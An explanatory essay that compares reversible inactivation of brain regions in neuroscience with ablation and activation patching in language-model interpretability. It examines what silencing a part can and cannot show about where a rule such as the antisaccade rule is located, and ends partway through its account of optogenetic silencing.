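# Reversible inactivation of brain regions and ablation in language models: what silencing a part shows about where a rule is located

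## Switching off a part to learn where a rule is kept

Reversible inactivation is the temporary silencing of a brain region. A researcher cools the region, injects a drug into it or uses light to suppress its cells, then observes what the animal can no longer do while the region is silent. The effect lasts from milliseconds to hours. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use a similar method on language models, the text-predicting networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT. They remove or overwrite the output of one part of the network while it runs and observe how the model's answers change. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define the field as the study of a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour. In both fields, an intervention means setting the activity of a part from outside and observing what changes.

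Researchers usually silence part of a system to find out where something happens. Oguchi and Sakagami (2022) give the reasoning in *Dissecting the Prefrontal Network With Pathway-Selective Manipulation in the Macaque Brain*: if an intervention in a brain region disturbs a behaviour, then that region is responsible for the behaviour. This is a natural inference, but "responsible" is vague, especially when the behaviour depends on a rule.

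### The antisaccade task

A rule here means a mapping from situations to responses that can switch while the stimuli stay the same. The antisaccade task is a standard laboratory example. A saccade is a quick jump of the eyes. In the task, a monkey or person stares at a spot in the middle of a screen until a light appears off to one side. One rule requires the subject to look at the light (a prosaccade), and the other requires the subject to look the opposite way (an antisaccade).

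*Macaque anterior cingulate cortex deactivation impairs performance* describes an experiment on part of the frontal lobe. Monkeys had to hold their gaze on a central spot for a little over a second. A small white stimulus then appeared 8 degrees to the left or right, and they had half a second to make the correct eye movement and earn a drink. After 15 to 25 correct trials the rule reversed without any signal, so the monkeys could discover the change only from whether the drink arrived. Because nothing on the screen showed which rule was in force, they had to remember it from one trial to the next.

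Both rules use the same two lights and the same two eye movements but pair them differently. The monkey looks toward the light under the "toward" rule and to the opposite side under the "away" rule. If it performs both rules well, each light and each movement occurs about equally often under either one, so a difference in average brain activity between the rules can't come from the light alone or the movement alone. The rule doesn't have to be about left and right. In *Trajectories of Response Inhibition Development in Adolescence*, the light could appear at any of eight positions on a circle, and the monkey had to look at the point directly opposite.

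However, the two rules differ in difficulty. Looking at a sudden light is close to automatic, but looking away from it takes at least two further steps on the classical account: holding back the reflex and working out the opposite location. A monkey could therefore fail at antisaccades while still knowing which rule applies.

Language models can follow rules in this sense too. A capable model continues "hot" with "cold" after a list of English words paired with their opposites, and with "chaud" after a list of English words paired with their French translations.

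### Why recording is not enough

The obvious way to look for a rule in the brain is to record from neurons and find some whose activity differs between the two rules. Such neurons exist. *Neural Activity in the Macaque Putamen Associated with Saccades and Behavioral Outcome* describes one in the putamen, a structure deep in the brain. When the light was on the same side of the head as the neuron, the neuron's activity around the time of the eye movement was low under the toward rule but rose in a large burst under the away rule.

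This neuron may help the monkey apply the away rule, but it might only receive a copy of a decision that other regions have already made, or its activity might reflect the extra effort of an antisaccade. Recording alone can't separate these possibilities. Bell and Bultitude (2018), in *Methods matter*, treat a correlation between activity and behaviour as the usual first step in attributing a function to a region. They argue that to confirm the relation is causal, researchers must interfere with the region and find a measurable effect on behaviour.

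Recording a brain region's activity and silencing the region sometimes lead to very different conclusions about its role. The best-known case concerns the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region towards the back of the brain that is active when monkeys choose where to look. Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, trained monkeys to judge the direction of a moving pattern. LIP seemed a very likely place for the decision to be made, because its neurons' firing resembled a running tally of the evidence and fluctuations in that firing correlated strongly with the animal's later choices. But *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* reports that when the team silenced LIP, this had no effect on the decision process. A news item from the researchers' university,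 UT Austin's *Dr Alex Huk publishes in Nature*, suggests that signals of this kind may reflect secondary processes.

However, when monkeys are free to pick either of two targets, silencing LIP in one hemisphere makes them choose the target on the opposite side less often. The null result on motion judgements may also need revising. A later paper, *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, reported that silencing parietal cortex did impair such decisions, with compensation following on two time scales. A region's contribution is easy to miss if the rest of the brain quickly compensates for its loss. So silencing a region can correct a conclusion drawn from recordings, but a failure to find an effect also needs checking.

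Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022), in *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, note that recordings link auditory cortex to nearly every behaviour that involves sound, but the effects of silencing it vary greatly. Without it, rodents can still locate sounds, while carnivores and primates are profoundly impaired. Recordings alone would not have revealed this difference.

### From lesions to reversible methods

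The oldest intervention is the lesion, the permanent destruction of brain tissue. Accident and disease produce lesions in people, and physicians have drawn conclusions from them for almost 200 years. But damage from a stroke follows the blood vessels rather than the boundaries between brain areas, and researchers typically test the patient days, weeks or even years later. In animals a surgeon can choose the site, but the animal still needs days to weeks to recover before testing, as Bell and Bultitude point out, and its brain may have reorganised by then. Brain plasticity tends to reduce the deficits that lesions cause, according to the review *Reversible deactivation of cerebral network components*. If a lesion has no visible effect, the region may have played no part in the task, or another part of the brain may have taken over its function.

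Permanent damage also makes it hard to tell which function was impaired. An animal that fails a memory test after a lesion may have lost the memory, but *Neural Plasticity and Memory* (2007) lists problems with attention, motivation and the senses among other possible causes. Researchers can rule out some of these explanations by silencing a region only while the animal learns, then testing the animal once the region is working again.

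Salsbury and Horel (1983), in *A cryogenic implant for producing reversible functional brain lesions*, list several practical advantages of reversible lesions. Each animal serves as its own control, because the experimenter can measure its behaviour before, during and after the silencing. The experimenter can also repeat the experiment on the same animal with the same region silenced, and can delay testing until the effects of surgery have worn off. If the task is slow enough, the experimenter can silence a region during only one part of it.

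Reversible methods leave the brain less time to reorganise than permanent damage does, but Slonina and colleagues warn that some plasticity occurs very rapidly. Temporary and permanent loss can also have opposite effects. Bell and Bultitude cite work on the frontal eye fields, an area that helps control gaze. Patients with permanent damage there were worse at inhibiting eye movements, whereas healthy people became better at it when magnetic pulses through the skull disrupted the same area. If the two methods were interchangeable, these results would imply that the area both supports and hinders the same ability.

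### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into an initial vector, a long list of numbers called its embedding. A stack of layers then revises these vectors, and the model uses the result to predict the next token.

The most useful picture for intervention comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token position has a residual stream, a running sum that starts with the embedding and grows as the model's components add to it. A component reads the current sum, computes something from it and adds the result back in. If $h_0$ is the embedding, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

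$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $\text{Attn}_k$ and $\text{MLP}_k$ are the outputs of the two kinds of component in layer $k$.

The attention part of a layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel, and their outputs are added together. Heads move information between positions. For each token, a head calculates how much weight to give to the tokens the model has read so far, mixes information from them in those proportions, and adds the mixture to the stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues stress that which tokens a head draws on is separable from what it copies from them. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It passes the position's vector through a set of artificial neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions, and adds the result back to the stream.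 Barez and colleagues describe a rough division of labour in which heads mostly route information while MLPs often transform it or retrieve facts.

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit makes a token more likely to come next. A component can be a head, an MLP layer, a single neuron or a direction, which is a particular pattern of values across the vector.

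Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can remove one term and leave the others in place. No operation on a brain is likely to be more precise. (The formula omits a normalisation step that rescales the stream, so the terms are a little less independent than they look.) But every later component takes the altered sum as input, so its own output may change.

### Reading a model and changing it

Ablation replaces a component's output with an uninformative value, such as zero or the component's average. Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its activation from a run on another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher saves an activation from a run on "The Louvre is in", inserts it into the Colosseum run and checks whether the scores shift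 from "Rome" towards "Paris".

Researchers need ablation even though they can inspect every number inside a model, a far more complete record than any neuroscientist has of a brain. Finding information in a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it. The usual way to look for such information is with a probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict some property of the text from the activations. Information added to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, so a probe may well detect something that no later component uses.

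Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this on BERT, an older language model trained to fill in missing words. They trained a probe for a grammatical property, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this until new probes did no better than guessing the most common answer. For broad parts of speech, such as noun or verb, the deletion cut BERT's word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Deleting the same number of random directions lowered it by only about 4 points, so the damage was fairly specific to part of speech. A probe could also identify the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing, but after that information was deleted, BERT's word-prediction accuracy was 94.2%, slightly above the original 94.0%.

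Across the six properties in the study, how well a probe could read a property was almost unrelated to how much removing it hurt BERT's performance. Six is a small number, but *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reran the experiment and found the same overall pattern. Elazar and colleagues sensibly explain the phrase-boundary result by suggesting that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them by the point where they were deleted. If so, the experiment shows that the information is unused at that point but shows little about the rest of the network.

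*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) reports a similar complication in much smaller models trained on strings of nested brackets. To close a bracket correctly, the model must track which opening bracket is still unmatched. Probes could read how deeply the brackets were nested, but removing the corresponding directions from the residual stream barely affected performance. Blocking the attention link from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with about 1.4 for a random link. Further interventions, on the calculations that decide where the head attends, showed that the depth signal does help to direct attention. Even in these models, which had only two layers with one head each, it took more than one kind of intervention to establish what the signal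 does.

Probes can also miss activations that affect a model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in the middle layers of image models that count objects, patching the activations for an object could flip the answer even though probes recovered little about the count from them. The paper also cautions that patching identifies activations that influence the answer but doesn't show whether they carry reliable information about the task or only transmit an intermediate signal.

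A monkey may start glancing at a light when it should look away, just after researchers silence a patch of its frontal cortex. The patch might store the lasting change made by training, keep the current rule active between trials, or relay the rule from elsewhere. It could also have nothing to do with the rule and just keep other regions working. Each of these would produce the same errors, so the errors alone don't show where the rule is kept. The same problem arises when a language model loses a rule after an ablation.

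## The argument from a lost behaviour to a location

When researchers conclude from a silencing experiment that a rule is in a particular place, they rely on a short argument:

1. Researchers silenced part X.
2. While X was silent, behaviour under rule R failed.
3. So R is located in X.

The first two lines report what happened. The third doesn't follow from them without further premises, and its meaning depends on what "located in" means.

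### Measuring the effect

"Failed" has to mean failed compared with something. The usual comparison is a sham intervention, in which the researcher does everything except silence the part. With a cooling device, that could mean running the equipment without lowering the temperature. Let $Y$ be performance under rule R, such as the proportion of correct antisaccades. The effect of silencing X is then

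$$\text{effect}(X) = E[\,Y \mid do(X = \text{silent})\,] - E[\,Y \mid do(X = \text{sham})\,]$$

where $E$ is the expected value, roughly the average over many trials. If a monkey gets 90% of antisaccades right under the sham and 55% right while X is silent, the effect is −35 percentage points.

The "do" comes from causal inference and marks a value that the experimenter has set. Without it, the first term would be the average over trials on which X happened to be quiet. A drowsy monkey, for example, might have a quiet frontal cortex and make many errors without the quiet cortex causing them.

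The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* explains interventions with a gas grill. The flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and the cooking of the meat depends on the flame. To represent an intervention on the flame, we replace its equation with a fixed value, such as "low". The meat then cooks less, but the gas level stays the same, because the change affects only what depends on the flame. *Towards causal mechanisms of consciousness through focused transcranial brain stimulation* describes inhibiting part of a brain as a "do operation" of this kind. For neural networks, *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines the basic intervention in the same way, as replacing the function that computes a variable with a constant.

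The replacement is exact in a language model but only approximate in a brain, because the researcher controls a temperature, a drug dose or a beam of light and can't set firing rates directly. Jazayeri and Afraz (2017), in *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code*, therefore treat causal claims about variables that researchers control only indirectly as a matter of degree. They also point out that an intervention establishes causation only for the variable that the researcher controls. Suppose researchers control the neurons that run from area A to area B, and both the activity in B and the animal's behaviour change. The experiment shows that those neurons affect both, but the link between B and the behaviour is still only a correlation unless the researchers can rule out other routes from A to the behaviour.

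### Four meanings of "located in"

A monkey that breaks the "away" rule while X is silent makes the same errors whether X stores the rule, holds it, relays it or enables other parts. Only the reason for the errors differs:

| Role of X | What X does | Why silencing X causes errors |
|---|---|---|
| Store | Contains the lasting change that training made | The monkey can't use what it learned |
| Hold | Keeps "away" active from one trial to the next | The monkey loses track of the current rule |
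| Relay | Passes the rule on to the parts that move the eyes | The rule doesn't arrive |
| Enable | Keeps other parts working | The other parts can't apply the rule |

Neuroscientists mark part of this distinction by calling a region instructive if it supplies information about the task, and permissive if other regions merely need it in order to function.

In a language model, storing and holding correspond roughly to weights and activations. Training sets the weights, and the model computes the activations afresh for each prompt. Ablating a head's output doesn't separate the two, because it removes the joint contribution of the head's weights and its current activations.

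Neuroscientists face the same ambiguity when they study memory. *Function Ascription Practices in Circuit Interventions* (Mace, 2025) discusses experiments on the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus. Researchers in Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory labelled cells that were active while mice explored one place, then reactivated those cells with light while the mice received foot shocks somewhere else. When the mice returned to the first place, they froze in fear, although they had never been shocked there. The researchers concluded that the cells stored a memory of that place. Mace counts at least six functions that fit the result. The cells might store all or part of the memory, or they might index a memory that the cortex stores. They might also play a modulatory role that enables another structure to perform the memory function. The experiment fits both storing and indexing, although the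 two are incompatible. Because the researchers activated the cells, their experiment shows that the ambiguity affects activation as well as silencing.

Mace recommends "subtractive analysis", which means choosing a few candidate functions and varying the experiment until they predict different results. In one of Mace's examples, Bernier and colleagues silenced the dentate gyrus and found that mice needed it to acquire a fear memory but not to recall it. The team then let some mice explore a similar but harmless place before training. With the dentate gyrus silent, these mice froze less than usual where they had been shocked, while mice without the extra experience froze more than usual in the harmless place. The team attributes both changes to the mice having become worse at telling the two places apart. Repeating the original test would not have revealed this. But Mace concedes that the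 candidates come from earlier research and researchers' own interests, so the true function may not be among them.

### Necessary and sufficient parts

A part is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails when the part is silent. It is sufficient if putting it into the right state produces the behaviour, given that the rest of the system is working. According to Slonina and colleagues, silencing tests whether a region is indispensable, and stimulation tests whether its activity is enough to shape behaviour. They cite an experiment in which monkeys sorted sounds into categories. Stimulating one auditory area, AL, pushed the monkeys towards the choice that matched the sound frequencies its cells respond to most strongly, but stimulating another, ML, did not.

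Whether a region is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour depends on the conditions of the test. Researchers had argued in several studies that the dentate gyrus isn't necessary for recalling a memory, yet activating cells there can be enough to trigger recall. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* sensibly concludes that "not necessary" means only that the animal can do without the region under defined conditions.

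Silencing one part at a time can be misleading, as a toy example with made-up accuracies shows. Suppose a monkey makes 90% of its antisaccades correctly when the "away" rule is available, and 20% when it isn't, because without the rule it mostly looks at the light. Two parts of its brain, A and B, are involved with the rule.

| Silenced | Either part is enough (OR) | Both parts are needed (AND) | Each part adds a share |
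|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (sham) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| A only | 90% | 20% | 55% |
| B only | 90% | 20% | 55% |
| A and B | 20% | 20% | 20% |

In the OR column, silencing A or B alone has no effect because the other part can carry the rule. A researcher who silenced them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither is involved. In the AND column, silencing either part abolishes the rule because it needs both. One laboratory could silence A, another could silence B, and each could wrongly conclude that it had found the rule's only location.

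The effects of silencing each part alone don't measure its share of the rule either. Silencing both parts together lowers the score by 70 points in every column, but the two single effects add up to 0 in the OR column and −140 in the AND column. They add up to −70 only when each part contributes an independent share.

Testing for sufficiency reverses the pattern. If we silence both parts and then restore A alone, accuracy returns to 90% in the OR case and stays at 20% in the AND case. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point about patching in language models. They add that AND structures can arise when a later attention head depends on an earlier one, and OR structures when several heads do the same job in parallel.

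Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for all three patterns in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. The model had to continue sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the right name. They removed one or two connections into the same component and measured how far the model's predictions moved. In AND groups, removing one connection did about as much damage as removing two. In OR groups, removing one did little damage. In the additive groups (ADDER gates), removing two did much more damage than removing one.

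This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the team had already used intervention results to sort the connections into the three types. A more informative result is that the connections in an OR group almost always came from components with the same function, while those in an AND group typically came from components with different functions. We would expect this if OR groups are backups and AND groups are steps that must work together.

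Neuroscientists have long faced the same difficulty. They once hoped that lesion studies would show which regions are necessary for a task, that measurements of brain activity would show which are sufficient, and that combining the two would identify the regions that are both. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* explains that they had to revise this hope because different systems in the brain can produce the same behaviour, a property called degeneracy. For some functions, there may be no region that is both necessary and sufficient.

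### Backups that start only when needed

Philosophers call the OR case overdetermination. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Billy and Suzy throw rocks at a window at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. Suzy's throw is a cause of the breakage, even though the window would have broken without it.

In a related case, called preemption, Billy throws only if Suzy doesn't. Let $S$, $B$ and $W$ equal 1 if Suzy throws, Billy throws and the window breaks, and 0 otherwise. Then

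$$B = 1 - S, \qquad W = \max(B, S)$$

If Suzy throws ($S=1$), the backup stays inactive ($B=0$) and the window breaks ($W=1$). If we intervene to set $S=0$, $B$ becomes 1 and $W$ stays at 1, so the effect of Suzy's throw shows up only if we also hold $B$ at its original value of 0, in which case the window survives. A silencing experiment has the same problem when a backup becomes active only after the main part is silenced. The remedy is to silence the main part while holding the backup at its normal level. This is straightforward in a language model but usually not in a brain, as Mace stresses, because researchers can't fix the activity of the rest of a circuit while they intervene on one part of it.

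Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability methods will systematically miss overdetermined causes for this reason. Mueller also describes a way to miss a cause that needs no backup. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker survived because of ducking, and ducked because of the boulder, but would also have survived with no boulder. So silencing a part can leave a behaviour unchanged even when that part influences the one that controls the behaviour.

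Mueller found something similar in Pythia 70M, a small language model that predicts "4" after a list numbered 1, 2, 3. An earlier search had kept only the components that affected the final prediction. It found one that promotes the next item in a sequence, but none that fed into it. Mueller repeated the search, measuring effects on that component instead of on the final prediction, and found components that respond to individual numbers, to lists of numbers and to increasing sequences. These components help to build the counting rule, but the original measurement had missed them.

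### The four premises

To reach a conclusion about location, researchers need to add some or all of these premises:

1. The intervention acts only on X.
2. The loss concerns rule R and not general ability.
3. No other part can take over from X.
4. X contains the rule and doesn't merely pass it on.

A deficit supports "R is in X" only if premises 1, 2 and 4 hold. A null result supports "R is not in X" only if premise 3 holds, the intervention silenced X, and the task was sensitive enough to reveal a loss. Premise 3 also matters when there is a deficit, because a partial backup makes the deficit smaller than X's normal contribution.

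Premise 1 can fail in more than one way. Jazayeri and Afraz distinguish direct effects on unintended targets, such as nerve fibres passing through the area, from effects downstream of the intended target. Downstream effects aren't always a problem, because a part that holds a rule has to affect other parts to guide behaviour. The inference fails when the disturbance elsewhere causes the errors by itself.

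On premise 2, Jazayeri and Afraz offer an old riddle. If removing a transistor from a radio adds noise to the sound, is it the transistor's job to reduce noise? It might be, but a radio can become noisy for many reasons, as a monkey can fail at antisaccades for many reasons. They also quote the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz, who wrote in 1968 that the bare finding that a treatment affects a task is little more than "a confession that one has a research program".

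Null results are also hard to interpret because silencing may push a region into a state that it never reaches in normal life. If the behaviour survives, the region may be irrelevant, or the intervention may have reached the right neurons but missed the pattern of activity that matters. Jazayeri and Afraz rank such null results among the least informative.

Premises 1 and 2 help exclude the enabling reading, and premise 4 excludes relaying. Even if all four premises are true, "contains" could mean either that X stores the lasting change or that X holds the current rule.

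### Claims that go beyond the intervention

Interpretability papers often state the conclusion without the premises. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims onto three rungs, from lowest to highest: what correlates with what, what changes on average when someone intervenes, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Ablation and patching belong on the middle rung. If changing some activations changes how often a model refuses harmful requests, researchers can report that effect for the prompts they tested, but they can't yet say they have found the refusal mechanism, because other parts might do the same job.

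Joshi and colleagues put words such as "stores", "encodes" and "the circuit" on the top rung. In a pilot study of 50 papers, they found that 53.5% of the claims used wording that could suggest more than the method supported, or 47% excluding certain conventional phrases. Language models did most of the labelling, and seven of them agreed only moderately about how strong a claim's wording was. The study also ignored hedges, so it graded "may encode" the same as "encodes". Joshi and colleagues warn that the figure measures wording, not the reliability of the findings.

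They also place necessity on the top rung, since it concerns whether the output for a particular input would have changed without the part. That seems too strict for language models, because a researcher can rerun the identical prompt with the part ablated and see whether the answer changes, whereas a monkey never faces exactly the same trial twice. Their objection to "the circuit" is harder to answer, because a part can be necessary without being the only place that matters, as the AND column shows.

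### Causal abstraction as a stricter standard

Geiger and colleagues propose a way to test more specific claims. They note that we already have a complete low-level explanation of any neural network, because its weights and activations account for everything it does. We lack a simpler description that people can follow and that is still true of the network. Causal abstraction gives "still true" a precise meaning. Researchers write down a simple causal model of the task, match its variables to parts of the network, and check that intervening on a variable and intervening on the matching part of the network have matching results.

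Geiger and colleagues represent an ablation study with only three variables: the input, the output, and whether the ablation took place. None of these variables represents the rule or the values it could take. Ablation can therefore help show whether a network uses a concept, but not how it does so.

An interchange intervention can show more than ablation can. It uses activation patching to test a causal model. Suppose one prompt lists English words with their opposites and ends with "hot", so the language model answers "cold". A second prompt lists English words with their French translations and ends with "big", so the language model answers "grand". A simple causal model of the task has one variable for the rule and one for the word. If we keep the word "hot" but take the rule from the second prompt, the causal model predicts "chaud".

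Now copy part X's activation from the second prompt into the first. If X carries the rule and nothing else, the network should also answer "chaud". If it answers "grand", X probably carries the finished answer, or the word as well as the rule. If it still answers "cold", X may only enable other parts, or a backup may have preserved the original rule. In symbols, the test is whether

$$N_{X \leftarrow X(s)}(b) = C_{R \leftarrow R(s)}(b)$$

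where $N$ is the network, $C$ is the simple causal model, $b$ is the first prompt and $s$ is the second. The proportion of prompt pairs that pass is the interchange intervention accuracy.

Setting X to zero could lower the score for "cold" whether X carried the rule or only kept other parts working. Swapping can distinguish these cases, because a part that only enables others should work in much the same way under both rules. But a part that only relays the rule can pass this test as easily as one that holds it, because the rule is present in both parts.

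This test is much harder to run on a brain. Researchers would have to replace a region's "away" pattern with its "toward" pattern, which takes far finer control than silencing does. Jazayeri and Afraz judged in 2017 that the available tools were too crude to set a chosen pattern of activity reliably, and hoped for new tools that could control many neurons in a coordinated way.

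## How a brain region is silenced and restored

When researchers silence a brain region and infer a rule's location from the behaviour that is lost, they have to check that the region's neurons really went quiet. Neurons signal with spikes, brief electrical pulses that travel along a fibre (the axon) to synapses, where they trigger the release of a chemical transmitter onto the next cell. Cooling, the drug muscimol and optogenetics (controlling genetically altered cells with light) interrupt this signalling in different ways, so they leave different neurons active and disturb different neighbouring cells.

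### Cooling

The usual device is a cryoloop, a small loop of steel tubing that a surgeon places on the brain's surface or inside one of its folds. A pump pushes methanol or ethanol through a bath of dry ice and then through the loop. A tiny electrical thermometer measures the temperature, and the experimenter adjusts it by changing the flow.

In a recent example, Soyuhos, Zirnsak and colleagues (2026) implanted a pair of cooling loops, shaped to fill the fold, in the right parietal cortex of each of two monkeys (*Selective control of prefrontal neural timescales by parietal cortex*). The loops settled at about 5 °C within 5 to 10 minutes and stayed within 1 °C of the target for sessions of 30 to 60 minutes. The brain returned to its normal temperature about 2 minutes after cooling stopped. Firing may take longer to recover. Slonina and colleagues allow up to an hour, although Cooke, Goldring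 and colleagues (2012) saw activity return within minutes of rewarming (*Fabrication of an inexpensive, implantable cooling device for reversible brain deactivation*).

Girardin and Martin (2009) explain in *Cooling in cat visual cortex* that cold makes synapses release less transmitter. It also slows potassium channels, which end a spike, more than sodium channels, which start it, so each spike lasts longer. Most neurons stop responding at about 20 °C. Cooke and colleagues found that touching an animal's skin no longer drove spikes in cortex cooled to that temperature or below, and *Macaque anterior cingulate cortex deactivation impairs performance* reports that responses return to normal at 24 °C. The threshold isn't exact, since Girardin and Martin recorded responses to visual patterns from neurons that were probably colder than 20 °C.

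The loop has to be much colder than 20 °C because the tissue gets warmer with distance from it. If the loop is at temperature $T$ and the tissue warms by $g$ degrees per millimetre, the silence extends for roughly

$$d = \frac{20 - T}{g}$$

*Callosal Influence on Visual Receptive Fields* assumes a temperature gradient of 10 to 15 °C per millimetre. With the loop near 2 °C, the distance $d$ that silencing extends from it is therefore between 1.2 and 1.8 mm. The loop measured 5 by 3 mm, and adding 1.5 mm on every side gives 8 by 6 mm, which is the paper's estimate of the silenced area. For a loop at 5 °C, $d$ would be 1 to 1.5 mm.

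Measurements roughly agree on how deep cortex is cooled to 20 °C. *Effects of Cortical Cooling on Sound Processing in Auditory Cortex and Thalamus* (Jeschke, Ohl and Wang, 2022) reports 20 °C about 1.5 mm from a probe held at 5 to 6 °C in awake marmosets. *Acute Inactivation of Primary Auditory Cortex Causes a Sound Localisation Deficit* reports that in ferrets, temperatures fell below 20 °C down to about 1.75 mm under the centre of a cooling loop, but not more than 0.5 mm outside the loop. Ferret auditory cortex is typically about 1.5 mm thick, so the loop probably silenced every layer beneath its centre. Thicker cortex is harder to silence, and Soyuhos and colleagues give a thickness of 2 to 2.5 mm for a frontal area of the macaque. Girardin and Martin, who worked with cats, warn that surface cooling is unlikely to silence the deep layers completely. With their loop at 0 °C, the tissue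 2 mm down was still at 20 °C.

The volume silenced also depends on how closely the loop fits against the brain, so the same loop temperature can silence different volumes in two animals. In the experiment on the anterior cingulate cortex, the researchers held one monkey's loops at 1 to 3 °C but had to keep the other's at 14 to 15 °C, because that animal stopped working when they were colder. They suspect that a gap of about half a millimetre separated the first monkey's loops from the tissue. By their figure of 10 to 20 °C per millimetre, such a gap would leave the tissue surface 5 to 10 °C warmer than the loop, which would explain much of the difference in loop temperature.

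A rim of partly cooled neurons lies between the silent core and the normal tissue, and some of these neurons may fire more than usual. In *The Influence of Cold Temperature on Cellular Excitability of Hippocampal Networks*, all 25 hippocampal neurons in one test fired when cooled. After the researchers blocked the synapses, 20 of them stayed quiet, so most of the firing depended on input from other cells. The effect also occurs in a working brain. When Jeschke and colleagues cooled marmoset auditory cortex, responses to sound fell clearly in 44% of recorded neurons but rose in 18%.

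Cold can also affect axons that run through a region without connecting to any cell in it. If cooling blocks these fibres of passage, the lost behaviour may depend on the regions they connect. Bell and Bultitude list cooling among the methods that don't spare such fibres. But Girardin and Martin mention failures of conduction only at very low temperatures, so the axons right beside the loop are probably at greatest risk.

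Blood cooled by the loop could carry the cold to other parts of the brain. Coomber, Edwards and colleagues (2011), in *Cortical Inactivation by Cooling in Small Animals*, tested for this in the auditory system and found no significant cooling of the auditory thalamus, a deep structure that exchanges signals with the cortex. Orton, Poon and Rees (2012), in *Deactivation of the inferior colliculus by cooling demonstrates intercollicular modulation*, cooled one of a pair of midbrain structures in guinea pigs. The opposite structure, a few millimetres away, cooled by 4.3 °C on average, and two other parts of the hearing pathway cooled by no more than about 2 °C. All three stayed far above 20 °C, so the cold didn't silence them, though a drop of 4 °C could still alter how neurons respond.

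A thermometer shows only how cold one spot is, so the best check is an electrode in the cooled tissue. Girardin and Martin found that spikes widened by about 50% on average during cooling and recovered afterwards. They suggest using this widening to tell a neuron that is itself cold from one that has only lost input from a cold region. Jeschke and colleagues applied the test to the thalamus while they cooled the cortex. Spike widths in the thalamus changed by less than 0.1 ms in either direction and didn't recover on rewarming, which suggested that the electrode had drifted rather than that the thalamus had cooled.

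Soyuhos and colleagues cooled parietal cortex and recorded from frontal cortex, not from the cooled tissue. In separate sessions, they used changes in eye movements to confirm that the cooling worked. That check is reasonable for studying how frontal neurons react. But an argument about location would be circular if the only evidence that a region was silent came from the behaviour that the silence was supposed to explain.

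### Muscimol

Muscimol imitates GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter. It binds to GABA-A receptors on a neuron and opens channels that let chloride ions through the cell's membrane, which makes excitatory input less likely to make the cell spike. Muscimol acts directly on any cell that has the receptor, including the excitatory cells that carry a region's output, although Slonina and colleagues, like Bell and Bultitude, describe such drugs as working through inhibitory neurons.

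The experimenter injects a small volume of the drug through a fine needle, which can reach structures too deep for a cooling loop. Because the drug acts on receptors found mostly on cell bodies and their input branches, axons passing through the region can keep conducting signals. This is the drug's main advantage over cooling for arguing where a function is located.

Its main drawback is that it is slow. Bell and Bultitude report that it takes 10 to 20 minutes to reach full effect and a few hours to wear off, with traces remaining for up to 24 hours. The experimenter therefore can't restore the region halfway through a session to see whether the behaviour comes back, and usually has to compare behaviour on different days.

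The drug keeps spreading during the session while the tissue breaks it down, so the silenced volume keeps changing and is hard to reproduce in the next session. Cooke and colleagues give this as an argument for cooling. An error that appears late could come from a neighbouring region that the drug has only just reached. Muscimol spreads particularly far, whereas GABA spreads very little. Slow-release polymers give some control over the spread.

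How the drug enters the brain can change the result. In the rodent experiments that Slonina and colleagues compare, muscimol injected at four sites in auditory cortex mildly impaired the animals' ability to tell sound frequencies apart, but muscimol applied to the surface impaired it severely. Both methods could fairly be described as inactivating auditory cortex with muscimol. Some researchers attach the drug to a marker that is visible in a brain scan. Bell and Bultitude note that this shows where the drug went but not whether it worked, so researchers still need an electrode to check that.

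### Optogenetic silencing

Optogenetics requires genetically modifying neurons first. Typically, an injected virus carries the gene for an opsin, a light-sensitive protein, into neurons near the injection site, and an optical fibre later delivers light to them. The experimenter can then silence the region in one of two ways.

One way to silence a brain region with light is to put an inhibitory opsin into its excitatory neurons, so that light stops them directly. This affects only cells that have made enough of the opsin and receive enough light. Another way is to put an excitatory opsin, such as channelrhodopsin, into the inhibitory neurons. Light then makes these neurons fire and suppress the excitatory neurons around them. Because each inhibitory neuron contacts many others, the silencing can extend beyond the lit tissue.

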